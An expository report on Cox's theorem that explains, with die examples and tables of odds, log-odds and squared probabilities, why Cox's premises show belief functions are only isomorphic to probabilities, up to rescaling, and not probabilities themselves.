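# What Cox's Theorem Establishes: Being a Probability and Being Isomorphic to One

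## Belief functions, probabilities and changes of scale

In 1946, the physicist Richard T. Cox published a theorem about numbers that represent how strongly a person believes something. If those numbers are related to each other in certain ways, a change of scale turns them into probabilities. Writers on Bayesian statistics and artificial intelligence have often cited Cox's theorem for the stronger claim that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities.

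A fair six-sided die shows the difference between being a probability and being isomorphic to one. A person could record how likely each event is as a probability p or as odds, p/(1 − p). Although nobody does, they could also record it as the square of the probability, p².

| Event | Probability | Odds | Squared probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows one | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/36 |
| It shows one or two | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
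| It shows an even number | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| It shows three or more | 2/3 | 2 | 4/9 |
| It shows some number from one to six | 1 | infinite | 1 |

All three columns rank the events in the same order, but only the probabilities add. The die cannot show both one and two, and their probabilities, 1/6 and 1/6, add to 1/3, the entry for "one or two". Adding the odds gives 2/5, but the table has 1/2. Adding the squares gives 1/18, but the table has 1/9.

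### Belief functions and probability functions

A belief function Bel assigns a real number Bel(A|B) to each proposition A, supposing any proposition B that could be true. For example, Bel(six|even) is a person's confidence that a die shows six, supposing that it shows an even number. When B is certain, this is written Bel(A). The supposition may be false. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) excluded only self-contradictory suppositions, and thought it was often worthwhile to reason from a false hypothesis. Cox assigned his numbers to propositions, whereas the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, assigns them to events (sets of possible outcomes). Halpern regards the difference as minor because one can translate either way.

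Initially, a higher number means more confidence, and Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, starts by giving the numbers no other meaning. Since any two real numbers can be ordered or are equal, a person with a belief function can compare any two propositions, such as rain in Lisbon next Tuesday and life on one of Jupiter's moons. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, calls this a strong assumption. Supporters of some rival theories reject it and describe a person's attitude to a proposition with a pair of numbers. One of those rivals, Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, uses "belief functions" in a more specialised sense, but here the term has only its general meaning.

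A probability function is a function P that is never negative, assigns 1 to any proposition that is certain, and satisfies P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. It follows that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A) and that no value is above 1. The addition rule, called additivity, applies to any finite number of mutually incompatible propositions. The standard axioms, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, extend it to infinite sequences, which matters in this report only where noted.

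Nothing in these axioms is about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that normalised mass, length and volume satisfy them too. For example, the weights of a loaf's slices, each taken as a fraction of the whole loaf's weight, give a probability function.

Conditional probabilities need one more rule. The probability of A on the supposition of B is P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. Multiplying out, and allowing for a background supposition C, gives the product rule:

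P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).

For the die, the probability of an even number is 1/2. Supposing an even number, the probability of more than three is 2/3, since four and six qualify and two does not. The product is 1/3, which is indeed the probability of "four or six". (The squared probabilities obey the product rule as well, since 1/4 times 4/9 is 1/9. So it is addition, and not multiplication, that tells the squares apart from the probabilities.)

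A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, as distinct from the number that represents it. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey the probability axioms. This thesis needs an argument, because the axioms also hold of things that have nothing to do with belief, such as proportions of a loaf of bread. The best-known arguments appeal to betting or to the accuracy of beliefs. Cox's theorem looks like another argument for probabilism, and an attractive one, because it starts from how beliefs in connected propositions depend on each other.

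### Being a probability and being isomorphic to one

One might prove that a person's belief function, Bel, is itself a probability function, or that g(Bel) is a probability function for some rescaling g. A rescaling is a single continuous function, always increasing or always decreasing, that applies to every value of Bel. For the column of squares, g is the square root. For the column of odds, g takes odds of o to o/(1 + o), so 1/5 becomes 1/6 and 1/2 becomes 1/3.

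The same g must apply to every proposition. If each proposition could have its own change of scale, any numbers could be turned into any others, and the claim that a rescaling exists would be trivial. A single g cannot separate two propositions with the same value, and it cannot reverse the order of some pairs while keeping the order of others. Suppose someone gives 0 to whatever is impossible, 1 to whatever is certain, and 1/2 to everything in between. No single g can turn these values into probabilities. Each face of the die has the value 1/2, so g(1/2) must be 1/6 for the six faces to add up to 1. But "even" also has the value 1/2, and because it covers three faces, g(1/2) would have to be 3/6.

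Halpern states the exact condition as follows. Let W be the set of all possible outcomes, and let U and V be events, with U not empty. Then Bel is isomorphic to a probability measure if there is a continuous, one-to-one function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers such that

1. g(Bel) is a probability measure on W, and
2. g(Bel(V|U)) × g(Bel(U)) = g(Bel(V and U)).

"Measure" here means a probability function on events. "One-to-one" means g never gives the same result for two different numbers, and "onto" means every real number is the result of applying g to some number.

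The definition does not need to say that g is increasing or decreasing, because a continuous one-to-one function on the real line must be one or the other. If g were neither, there would be three numbers a < b < c with g(b) above both g(a) and g(c), or below both. If g(b) is above both, then by continuity g takes any value between g(b) and the larger of g(a) and g(c) both between a and b and between b and c, so it is not one-to-one. The same argument works with the inequalities reversed if g(b) is below both. The function g is increasing if the belief function rises with confidence, and decreasing if it measures doubt instead.

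Condition 2 is the product rule for the rescaled values. Without it, only the unconditional beliefs would have to look like probabilities, and the conditional ones could be anything. A person could give each face of the die 1/6 and add correctly but, on the supposition of an even number, give 9/10 to six and 1/20 each to two and four. Each of those lists is a probability function by itself, but no g satisfies both conditions. The rescaled values of the six equal faces must add up to 1, so g(1/6) is 1/6, and g(1/2), the value for "even", is 1/2. By the product rule, g(9/10) must then be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. But g is increasing and 9/10 is larger than 1/2, so g(9/10) must also be larger than 1/2.

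Strictly, the column of odds is not a belief function, because certainty has infinite odds and infinity is not a real number. Van Horn fixes this by first compressing the scale with a function such as the arctangent. The arctangent of the odds runs from 0 for impossibility to π/2 for certainty, and another continuous, increasing function converts it to the probabilities.

*Quantifying Rational Belief* (Caticha, 2009) derives the sum and product rules as unique "up to regraduations", that is, up to rescaling. Van Horn stresses that a rescaling is always reversible, so replacing the original numbers with the rescaled ones loses no information.

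### What a scale fixes

Whether a change of scale alters anything of substance depends on what the numbers measure. The usual vocabulary comes from a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces. On an ordinal scale, such as the one for mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers matters. A higher number means a harder mineral, but the gaps between numbers mean nothing. Any strictly increasing change of the numbers therefore gives an equally good ordinal scale.

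Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale. Converting to Fahrenheit means multiplying by a constant and adding another, which preserves comparisons of differences. If the temperature rose twice as much in the morning as in the afternoon, it did so in both units. The conversion does not preserve ratios of the temperatures themselves. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example of a meteorologist who wants to call one day twice as warm as another. The days are at 90 and 45 degrees Fahrenheit, a ratio of two, but in Celsius they are at 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, a ratio of about four and a half.

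Length and temperature in kelvins are both on ratio scales. Zero is fixed and only the unit can be chosen, so a table twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches. Lengths also add when rods are laid end to end. A ruler marked with the squares of lengths would still rank the rods correctly, but its readings would not add, much like the squared column for the die.

Probabilities allow even less rescaling than lengths, because certainty has to be 1, which fixes the unit too. Percentages add just as probabilities do and differ only in setting certainty at 100. Odds and squared probabilities differ much more. In the table, "one or two" is twice as probable as "one", but its odds are two and a half times as large and its squared probability is four times as large. The steps from "one" to "one or two" and from "one or two" to "even" are equal in probability but unequal in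 odds and in squared probability. Converting odds to probabilities is therefore unlike converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The rescalings in Cox's theorem are as unrestricted as those that an ordinal scale permits.

Cox acknowledged this. In his 1961 book he compares measuring probability with measuring the steepness of a staircase, which one can give as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width. He wanted principles that would hold however one measures probability, as Carnot's principle holds on every scale of temperature. He remarks that if some number measures how far the evidence entitles a person to believe a proposition, then a hundred times that number, or its square, or its logarithm, measures it too. He allows "an arbitrary function" of the number, but the function must keep different values distinct, or it would destroy information. He treats the choice among these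 scales as a matter of convention, including the choice of 1 for certainty. Someone who speaks of "three chances in ten" is, on his account, using a scale on which certainty is 10.

### Cox's aim and his theorem

Cox (1946) already took the same attitude in the original paper, *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*. He first calls his numbers likelihoods, to avoid suggesting the conventional scale. He calls them probabilities only late in the argument, once he has chosen his conventions and the ordinary rules hold.

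Cox criticized the frequency theory, on which a probability is the proportion of cases in an "ensemble", an indefinitely large collection of repeated trials. The theory works well for a blindfolded draw from a box with two white balls and one black one, where a probability of 2/3 for white means that two thirds of the trials in the ensemble end with a white ball. But people also reason about probabilities where there is no ensemble. Cox's example is the probability that the universe contains more than one planetary system. Treating this as a frequency would require imagining a large number of universes, but the universe by definition includes everything.

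Cox also gives an example from number theory, the problem of finding the smallest number of cubes needed to write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of cubes. Proofs had narrowed the answer to between four and eight. G. H. Hardy concluded from tables of numbers up to a million that it was almost certainly not eight or seven and probably not six. The answer is a fixed number with no statistical scatter, yet Hardy weighed his evidence much as a gambler or a physicist would. The frequency theory cannot justify the rules of probability in such a case, and Cox thought that most ordinary reasoning involved cases without a proper ensemble.

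The economist John Maynard Keynes had already proposed a theory of probability as a logic of partial belief, and Cox was strongly inclined to accept its general outlook. But he disliked that Keynes took the rules of probability as axioms. They seemed to him too complicated for that, as if Euclid had listed Pythagoras's theorem among his assumptions. Cox wanted to derive the rules from what he called "two quite primitive notions" that did not depend on ensembles and that common sense would accept. These notions do not depend on bets either. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) distinguishes Cox's axiomatic route to subjective probability from the pragmatic one through betting behaviour.

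The first condition, on negation, is that how strongly a person believes not-A should depend only on how strongly they believe A. The second, on conjunction, is that belief in "A and B" should depend only on belief in B and belief in A on the supposition of B. Informally, the theorem is that any belief function that meets both conditions is isomorphic to a probability measure. A correct statement needs further assumptions, some about smoothness and some about how many different values Bel takes, and the result depends heavily on them.

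Many readers have taken more from the theorem than that. Halpern quotes the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who called it the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory", and reports a similar view from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who made it a cornerstone of his book on probability. Halpern himself notes in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that the result "does not claim that Bel is a probability measure", only that some rescaling makes Bel into one, which is what "isomorphic" means.

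Suppose someone's belief function for the die assigns each event the square of its probability. This function meets both of Cox's conditions, and taking square roots turns it into a probability function that obeys the product rule, so the theorem's conclusion holds for it. But the original function still gives 1/36 to each of the six faces, and those values add up to 1/6 rather than 1.

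## How Cox's premises lead to a rescaled probability

Cox's proof constructs a rescaling of belief using only how belief in "A and B" and belief in "not-A" depend on other beliefs. On a suitable scale, the rule for conjunction becomes multiplication. On some power of that scale, the rule for negation becomes subtraction from 1, and additivity follows from the two rules together. This differs from taking square roots of a belief function known to consist of squared probabilities, because Cox's proof does not assume that there are probabilities to recover.

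### What the proof assumes

The premises are:

1. Bel(A|C) is a real number, and logically equivalent propositions have the same value.
2. There is a conjunction function F such that Bel(A and B|C) = F(Bel(A|B and C), Bel(B|C)).
3. There is a negation function S such that Bel(not-A|C) = S(Bel(A|C)).
4. F and S are continuous. S is strictly decreasing, and F is strictly increasing in each argument, except where the other argument is the value for impossibility.

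The same F and S must work for every choice of A, B and C.

Cox supported the premise about conjunction with cases where uncertainties compound. Sir John Maundeville wrote in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. For this to be probable, it must be probable that Maundeville wrote from memory and not from imagination. Given that he did, it must be probable that his memory was sound, and given both, that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. Cox found the same pattern in a long run of luck at cards and in a long bank statement, where one mistaken addition makes the final balance wrong.

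F uses belief in A on the supposition of B, instead of simply belief in A, because Bel(A) and Bel(B) alone are not enough to determine the belief in "A and B". Heads and tails are equally credible for a fair coin, so an F that used only Bel(A) and Bel(B) would have to give "heads and tails" the same value as "heads and heads". But a single toss cannot land both ways, whereas "heads and heads" is just heads. Van Horn generalizes this argument by going through all the combinations of Bel(A), Bel(B), Bel(A|B) and Bel(B|A) that F might use. There are nine, allowing for the symmetry between A and B, and he eliminates five. The remaining four are Cox's choice and three others that add more inputs to it. Van Horn admits that he has no completely compelling reason to reject those three, but he prefers Cox's choice because it is the simplest and nobody seems to object to it.

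The usual argument for continuity is that a tiny increase in one belief should not make another belief jump. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, also argues that if B becomes more credible while A on the supposition of B stays the same, "A and B" should become more credible too. Some people accept only that it should not become less credible, but the proof needs the stronger condition. Cox himself required F and S to be twice differentiable, which is a stronger assumption than continuity.

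### From conjunction to multiplication

Consider four events, each contained in the one before: U₁, U₂, U₃ and U₄. With the die, they could be "any number", "three or more", "four or six" and "six". Let

x = Bel(U₄|U₃), y = Bel(U₃|U₂), z = Bel(U₂|U₁).

Since U₄ lies inside U₃, "U₄ and U₃" is just U₄, so Bel(U₄|U₂) = F(x, y). In the same way, Bel(U₃|U₁) = F(y, z). There are now two ways to calculate Bel(U₄|U₁). Going through U₃ gives F(x, F(y, z)), and going through U₂ gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are the value of the same event on the same supposition, so

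F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation. For the probabilities of the die, x and y are 1/2 and z is 2/3, and multiplying in either order gives 1/6.

As Halpern stresses, the argument proves the equation only for triples x, y, z that occur as belief values along such a chain. Under the density assumption, these triples come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers between 0 and 1, so the equation holds for all triples in that range because F is continuous. Without that assumption, a belief function on a finite set of outcomes can meet Cox's conditions and still have no rescaling that makes it a probability.

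The associativity equation goes back to the work of Niels Henrik Abel in 1826. Van Horn uses a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél, on which any continuous solution that is strictly increasing in both arguments is addition on another scale. In other words, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g with g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so w(x) = exp(g(x)) satisfies

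w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

Odds are an example, leaving aside the infinite odds of certainty. The conjunction function for odds is F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y), which does not look like multiplication. But w(x) = x/(1 + x) converts odds to probabilities, which combine by ordinary multiplication.

Aczél's proof takes eleven pages, according to Jaynes. Cox's is shorter because he could differentiate. Write F₁ and F₂ for the rates at which F changes with its first and second arguments, and G for the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiating the associativity equation by x and by y, and dividing one result by the other, gives

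G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y).

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) × G(y, z).

With x held fixed, the two left-hand sides are the y-derivative and the z-derivative of a single function of y and z. Differentiating the upper one by z must therefore give the same result as differentiating the lower one by y. The upper one equals G(x, y), which does not contain z, so that result is zero. Hence G(x, y) × G(y, z) does not change with y. This means that G(x, y) = rH(x)/H(y) for some constant r and some function H of one variable, because H(y) then cancels in the product. Substituting this back and integrating gives

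w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)^r,

where the logarithm of w is the integral of 1/H. Applying this formula twice to each side of the associativity equation leaves w(z) with the exponent r² on one side and r on the other. Since F is increasing in both arguments, r is positive, so it must be 1.

The function min(x, y) shows why F has to be strictly increasing. It returns the smaller of two numbers, is continuous and associative, and never decreases when x or y goes up. But min(x, x) = x, so if F were min, w would have to satisfy w(x) = w(x) × w(x) for every x. Every value of w would then be 0 or 1, and w could not be strictly increasing.

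Writing w(A|C) for w(Bel(A|C)), the result is the product rule:

w(A and B|C) = w(A|B and C) × w(B|C).

This also determines the values of certainty and impossibility. If A is certain, "A and B" is as credible as B, so multiplying w(B|C) by A's value must give w(B|C), and A's value is 1. If A is impossible, so is "A and B", so multiplying A's value by w(B|C) must leave A's value unchanged however credible B is. If w is increasing, A's value must then be 0.

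However, the product rule does not determine w uniquely. If w turns F into multiplication, so does every positive power of w, such as its square or square root, since (ab)^k = a^k × b^k.

### Negation and the exponent m

From here on, S acts on the values of w, so that w(not-A|C) = S(w(A|C)). Negating a proposition twice restores it, which gives S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this equation, but combining negation with the product rule gives a much more restrictive one.

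Let w(B) = y and w(A and B) = x, so that w(A|B) = x/y. Following Van Horn, one can calculate the value of "B and not-A" in two ways:

- The product rule gives it directly as w(B) × w(not-A|B), which is yS(x/y).
- Let D be the proposition that A and B are not both true, so w(D) = S(x). If B is false then D is true, so "not-B and D" is just not-B, and the product rule gives w(not-B|D) = S(y)/S(x). Negating, w(B|D) = S[S(y)/S(x)]. But "B and D" is the same as "B and not-A", so its value is S(x)S[S(y)/S(x)].

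Therefore

yS(x/y) = S(x)S[S(y)/S(x)].

With the die, let A be "even" and B "three or more". The probability of B is 2/3 and that of "A and B" is 1/3, so the probability of A given B is 1/2. The direct calculation gives 2/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3, the probability of "three or five". The other route uses D, which covers one, two, three and five. D has probability 2/3, and the probability of B given D is 1/2, so the result is again 1/3.

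The solutions of the negation equation are

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), for any positive number m.

Substitution confirms that they work. On the left,

yS(x/y) = y(1 − x^m/y^m)^(1/m) = (y^m − x^m)^(1/m).

On the right, S(y)/S(x) raised to the power m is (1 − y^m)/(1 − x^m). Subtracting this from 1 leaves (y^m − x^m)/(1 − x^m). Taking the power 1/m and multiplying by S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m) cancels the denominator and gives (y^m − x^m)^(1/m) again. The condition S(S(x)) = x also holds, because 1 − (1 − x^m) = x^m.

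Showing that there are no other solutions takes more work. Cox differentiated the equation twice, and Jaynes studied how S behaves close to certainty. Both in effect arrive at the differential equation S^(m−1)dS + x^(m−1)dx = 0. Integrating it shows that S^m + x^m is constant, and since S(0) = 1 the constant is 1. For any proposition A, then,

w(A)^m + w(not-A)^m = 1.

The exponent m is determined by the value v at which S(v) = v. Exactly one such value exists because S is continuous and decreasing, and a proposition with that value is just as credible as its negation, as heads is for a fair coin. Putting v into the equation gives 2v^m = 1, so m = log 2/log(1/v). If w(heads) is 1/2, then m is 1, and if w(heads) is 1/4, then m is 1/2. Replacing w by its square doubles log(1/v) and halves m, so w^m stays the same. Van Horn uses v to choose the exponent in advance, and then only has to prove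 that S(x) = 1 − x on the new scale.

### Where the numbers become probabilities

Up to this point the proof has deduced everything from the premises. The next step is a definition:

p(A|C) = w(A|C)^m.

Raising both sides of the product rule to the power m leaves its form unchanged, so p obeys the product rule. It also satisfies p(A|C) + p(not-A|C) = 1. The function g(x) = w(x)^m therefore rescales Bel to a probability.

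Cox openly treats this step as a choice, and he makes it twice. After deriving the product rule in his 1961 book, he considers calling the rescaled number "probability" and leaving the original one alone. Instead he reuses the original number's symbol for the rescaled one, reasoning that the function between them is arbitrary. Later the unspecified exponent appears, which he calls r. He notes that one could leave r unspecified and treat the rth power as the symbol of probability, but finds it "more convenient to take r as unity". He does not claim to have proved that the exponent is 1 for the numbers a person started with.

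Jaynes, who imagines designing a robot that reasons about plausibility, says that defining p as w^m loses no generality, because he has required only that w increase continuously from 0 to 1, and w^m does too. But he avoids the word "probability" until he has obtained actual numbers. Suppose the robot's information gives it no reason to favour any one of n propositions, exactly one of which is true. Swapping their labels leaves the robot in the same state of knowledge, so it must give them equal values. The values of p add up to 1, so each is 1/n. This holds whatever function connects p to the numbers the robot started with, and Jaynes concludes that a different function would change only how the robot's memory is designed, not its outward behaviour.

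He then calls p "probability" and says he chose this scale "not because it is more 'correct,' but because it is more convenient". He compares it to the Kelvin scale of temperature, on which the laws of thermodynamics take their simplest form. The argument about equal values doesn't show that this scale is more correct, because a robot that stored squared probabilities would assign 1/n² to each of the n propositions, and the same information would also determine that number.

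The physicists Podobnik and Živko (2005) take the same view in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*. They compare the choice of probability to the choice of a gauge in field theory, where physicists can change quantities called potentials without changing any prediction. One of their alternatives is the logarithm of probability. Certainty then has the value 0 and the product rule becomes a sum, but the rule for negation becomes awkward, because the exponentials of the values for A and not-A must add up to 1. Both rules are simple only on the probability scale. Calling the choice of scale a matter of convenience assumes that nothing about the beliefs themselves depends on it.

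### Additivity

So far we have shown only that p adds over a proposition and its negation. To extend this to any two incompatible propositions A and B, we can split "A or B" into the case where A is true and the case where A is false but B is true, which is "B and not-A".

Now suppose "A or B" is true. On that supposition, the values of A and not-A add up to 1. Multiplying both by p(A or B) and applying the product rule to each gives

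p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not-A).

If A and B are incompatible, B can be true only when A is false, so "B and not-A" is simply B. Then

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

If A and B are compatible, splitting B into "A and B" and "B and not-A" gives p(B and not-A) = p(B) − p(A and B), and therefore p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B). Repeating the argument extends additivity to any finite number of mutually incompatible propositions. Textbooks usually take additivity as an axiom, and Jaynes thought it a great advantage of Cox's approach that it proves additivity as a theorem. But the theorem is about p, and its derivation uses p(A) + p(not-A) = 1, which does not hold in general when p is replaced by Bel.

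### The proof applied to squared probabilities

Squared probabilities obey the product rule, so for a person whose Bel consists of them, F(x, y) = xy. F is already multiplication, so w can leave every number unchanged. For the four nested events used earlier, x and y are 1/4 and z is 4/9. Doing the two multiplications in either order gives 1/36, the person's value for six.

If A has the value x, its probability is √x, so not-A has probability 1 − √x and the value S(x) = (1 − √x)². This is the general solution (1 − x^m)^(1/m) with m = 1/2. We can check the exponent with a fair coin, where heads has the value 1/4 and 2 × (1/4)^(1/2) = 1.

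| Event A | Bel(A) | Bel(not-A) | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows one | 1/36 | 25/36 | 13/18 | 1 |
| It shows one or two | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1 |
| It shows an even number | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

This person's values satisfy the associativity and negation equations exactly, but they are not additive. "Three or five" and "four or six" each have the value 1/9, while "three or more", which combines them, has 4/9 rather than 2/9. The values become additive only in the last step of the proof, when p = w^(1/2) rescales them to 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

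The square root also turns F into multiplication, so one could have chosen it as w. Then m would be 1, with no separate final step, but taking the square root would still change the person's own numbers.

### Paris's theorem

Cox never collected his assumptions in one place, and Halpern found it hard to tell exactly what his proof needs. The one rigorous proof that Halpern knew of in 1999 was by the mathematician Jeff Paris, in a book of 1994. Paris assumes that F and S exist, as in Cox's premises, and adds five conditions:

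1. The values of Bel lie between 0 and 1.
2. Bel(∅|U) = 0 and Bel(U|U) = 1 for every non-empty event U, where ∅ is the impossible event.
3. S is decreasing.
4. F is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in each argument when both arguments are above 0.
5. For any numbers α, β and γ between 0 and 1, and any margin ε above 0, there are nested events U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ U₃ ⊇ U₄, with U₃ not empty, such that Bel(U₄|U₃), Bel(U₃|U₂) and Bel(U₂|U₁) are within ε of α, β and γ respectively.

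The theorem is that any Bel meeting these conditions is isomorphic to a probability measure. Any two fixed numbers could replace 0 and 1 as endpoints. Paris does not need to assume that S is continuous or differentiable. Van Horn explains that S is its own inverse, so a jump in S would leave a gap in the values that Bel takes, which the density assumption rules out.

Halpern regards the first four conditions as fairly easy to justify for anyone who accepts that a single number can represent a belief. He finds the fifth, density, problematic because no finite set of outcomes can satisfy it. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that the condition excludes even the roll of a pair of fair dice. They also judge Jaynes's proof incorrect as written, because he insisted on finite sets of propositions but relied on a step that needs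 an infinite one.

In 1946 Cox avoided the density assumption by assuming that the associativity and negation equations hold for all numbers, including those that no proposition has as its value. Halpern confirms that this assumption and Paris's first four conditions are enough for the theorem. The theorem then covers the person with squared probabilities even if their only beliefs are about one die, because xy and (1 − √x)² satisfy the equations for every number between 0 and 1. But Halpern finds it hard to see the negation equation as a natural requirement on numbers that are nobody's degree of belief.

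## Why the premises cannot single out the probability scale

If a belief function meets Cox's conditions, so does any continuous, strictly increasing function of it. Almost none of these rescaled functions are additive. Squared probabilities, for example, meet the conditions but are not additive. The conditions therefore imply that some rescaling of a person's belief function is additive, but not that the belief function itself is.

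### Relabelling a belief function

Suppose Bel meets the conditions with conjunction function F and negation function S, and let h be a continuous, strictly increasing function. Replacing each value of Bel by h of that value gives a new belief function, h(Bel), with the rules

F'(x, y) = h(F(h⁻¹(x), h⁻¹(y))) and S'(x) = h(S(h⁻¹(x))).

The new rule converts the new values back to the old scale, applies the old rule, and converts the result to the new scale. Each premise then carries over.

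- Bel gives each proposition a single real number on each supposition, and gives logically equivalent propositions the same number. Both remain true after applying h.
- Applying h to both sides of Bel(A and B|C) = F(Bel(A|B and C), Bel(B|C)) shows that F' is a conjunction function for h(Bel). The same step shows that S' is a negation function for it.
- The inverse of h is also continuous and strictly increasing. F' and S' are therefore continuous, F' increases wherever F does, and S' decreases because S does.
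- If F is associative, so is F'. Let a, b and c be the old values of x, y and z. Then F'(x, F'(y, z)) is h(F(a, F(b, c))), and F'(F'(x, y), z) is h(F(F(a, b), c)). These are equal because F is associative.
- Density survives because h is continuous. To get new values within some margin of three targets, it is enough to get old values sufficiently close to the corresponding old targets, and the density of Bel guarantees nested events with such values.

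Paris also requires 0 for impossibility and 1 for certainty, and any h that runs from 0 to 1 preserves these values. Not every h preserves Cox's stronger assumption that F and S are twice differentiable. Squared probabilities violate it at one point, because their negation function, (1 − √x)², is infinitely steep at 0. But the function h(x) = (x + x²)/2 and its inverse are both smooth from 0 to 1, so F' and S' are as smooth as F and S. Applied to the probabilities of a die, this h gives 7/72 to each face and 16/72 to "one or two", so the new values are not additive either.

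The negation equation, yS(x/y) = S(x)S[S(y)/S(x)], looks like an exception because it contains multiplication and division. However, it applies to a scale on which F is already multiplication. For an arbitrary scale, let u be Bel(A|B), y be Bel(B) and x be Bel(A and B), which is F(u, y). The two ways of calculating belief in "B and not-A" then give

F(S(u), y) = F(S(t), S(x)),

where t is the number for which F(t, S(x)) = S(y). Applying h to both equations gives the same equations for F' and S'.

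If a probability function P meets all of Paris's conditions, including density, then so does P². But P² is not additive, so the conditions do not imply additivity. The same example shows that they do not imply S(x) = 1 − x. A different h, such as the one that gives odds, shows that they do not imply F(x, y) = xy.

Van Horn proves that his requirements are consistent with each other by showing that probability distributions satisfy all of them. Squared probabilities also satisfy them, so they would have worked equally well in the proof.

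Adding more premises of the same sort would not help. Any condition that concerns only the order of the values, which values are equal, continuity, or the existence of some function connecting them will hold of h(Bel) whenever it holds of Bel. Singling out the probability scale would require a premise that is not neutral between scales, such as one that specifies a particular formula for S.

We have the same freedom in choosing a scale for length. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes a scale on which the lengths of joined rods multiply instead of adding. If a rod of m metres has the value 2^m, then rods of one and two metres have the values 2 and 4, and their combined length of three metres has the value 8. Formulas that involve length have to change with the scale. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is a constant k times the distance stretched. On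 the new scale a distance of zero has the value 1, so the unchanged formula would give a force of k for an unstretched spring. This error comes from failing to adjust the formula and does not count against the scale.

### The rules for odds, log-odds and squares

The same mistake is easy to make with odds. On a die, the odds of rolling an even number are 1. Given an even number, the odds that it is above three are 2. Multiplying these gives 2, but the odds of rolling an even number above three, which means a four or a six, are 1/2.

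To find the correct rule, convert odds of x to the probability x/(1 + x). The negation has probability 1/(1 + x), so its odds are 1/x. For a conjunction, multiply the probabilities x/(1 + x) and y/(1 + y), then convert the product back into odds by dividing it by 1 minus itself:

F(x, y) = xy/[(1 + x)(1 + y) − xy] = xy/(1 + x + y).

With x = 2 and y = 1 this gives 2/4, or 1/2, and negating "four or six" gives odds of 2 for the other four faces. Both are correct. The rule is also associative. For the chain from "any number" through "three or more" and "four or six" to "six", the odds are 2, 1 and 1, and grouping them either way gives 1/5.

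Log-odds, the logarithms of odds, are 0 for a proposition that is as credible as its negation. Negation changes their sign, so S(x) = −x. In the example, "even" has log-odds of 0 and "above three, given even" has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69. The conjunction rule in the table below gives "even and above three" log-odds of log 2 − log 4 = log(1/2), or about −0.69.

A scale can also assign smaller numbers to more plausible propositions. *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), a draft chapter of Jaynes's book, allows a scale on which certainty is 1 and impossibility is infinite. It treats the direction as a convention, because taking reciprocals converts one kind of scale into the other. People use such a scale when they speak of "one chance in six". For a roll of a fair die, "even" is 2 on this scale and "above three, given even" is 3/2, so "even and above three" is their product, 3, meaning one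 chance in three. The same check of the premises works for a decreasing h, because converting to the old scale and back reverses the order twice.

On each of these scales, the degrees of belief in two incompatible propositions still determine the degree of belief that one or the other is true, but the formula changes. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general formula, h(h⁻¹(x) + h⁻¹(y)), which for squares is (√x + √y)². "One" and "two" each have the value 1/36, so "one or two" has the value (1/6 + 1/6)², or 1/9.

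| Scale | not-A | A and B | A or B, if incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − x | xy | x + y |
| Odds | 1/x | xy/(1 + x + y) | (x + y + 2xy)/(1 − xy) |
| Log-odds | −x | x + y − log(1 + e^x + e^y) | log(e^x + e^y + 2e^(x+y)) − log(1 − e^(x+y)) |
| Squared probability | (1 − √x)² | xy | (√x + √y)² |
| One chance in x | x/(x − 1) | xy | xy/(x + y) |

In the "A and B" column, x is the value of A given B, and y is the value of B. In the last column, x and y are the values of A and B. Log-odds have the simplest rule for negation, and probabilities have the simplest rule for "or".

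The general properties of addition and multiplication hold in every row. Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, identify the laws that matter as associativity, commutativity and distributivity, and point out that rescaling does not affect them. Distributivity means that multiplying a sum by z gives the same result as multiplying each part by z and then adding. For squares, with the addition rule from the table, it becomes

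z(√x + √y)² = (√(zx) + √(zy))²,

which is true. Anyone who wants to prove that a system of beliefs can be rescaled to probability has to establish these laws, according to Arnborg and Sjödin. But because the laws hold in every row of the table, they cannot pick out the first row.

Without even assuming that degrees of belief are real numbers, Arnborg and Sjödin prove from these laws and some conditions on order that the values fit inside an ordered field. An ordered field is a number system with addition, multiplication and an order, like the real numbers, but it may also contain infinitesimals. The rules for "and" and "or" become the field's multiplication and addition. This result again establishes what the values correspond to, but not which labels a person started with.

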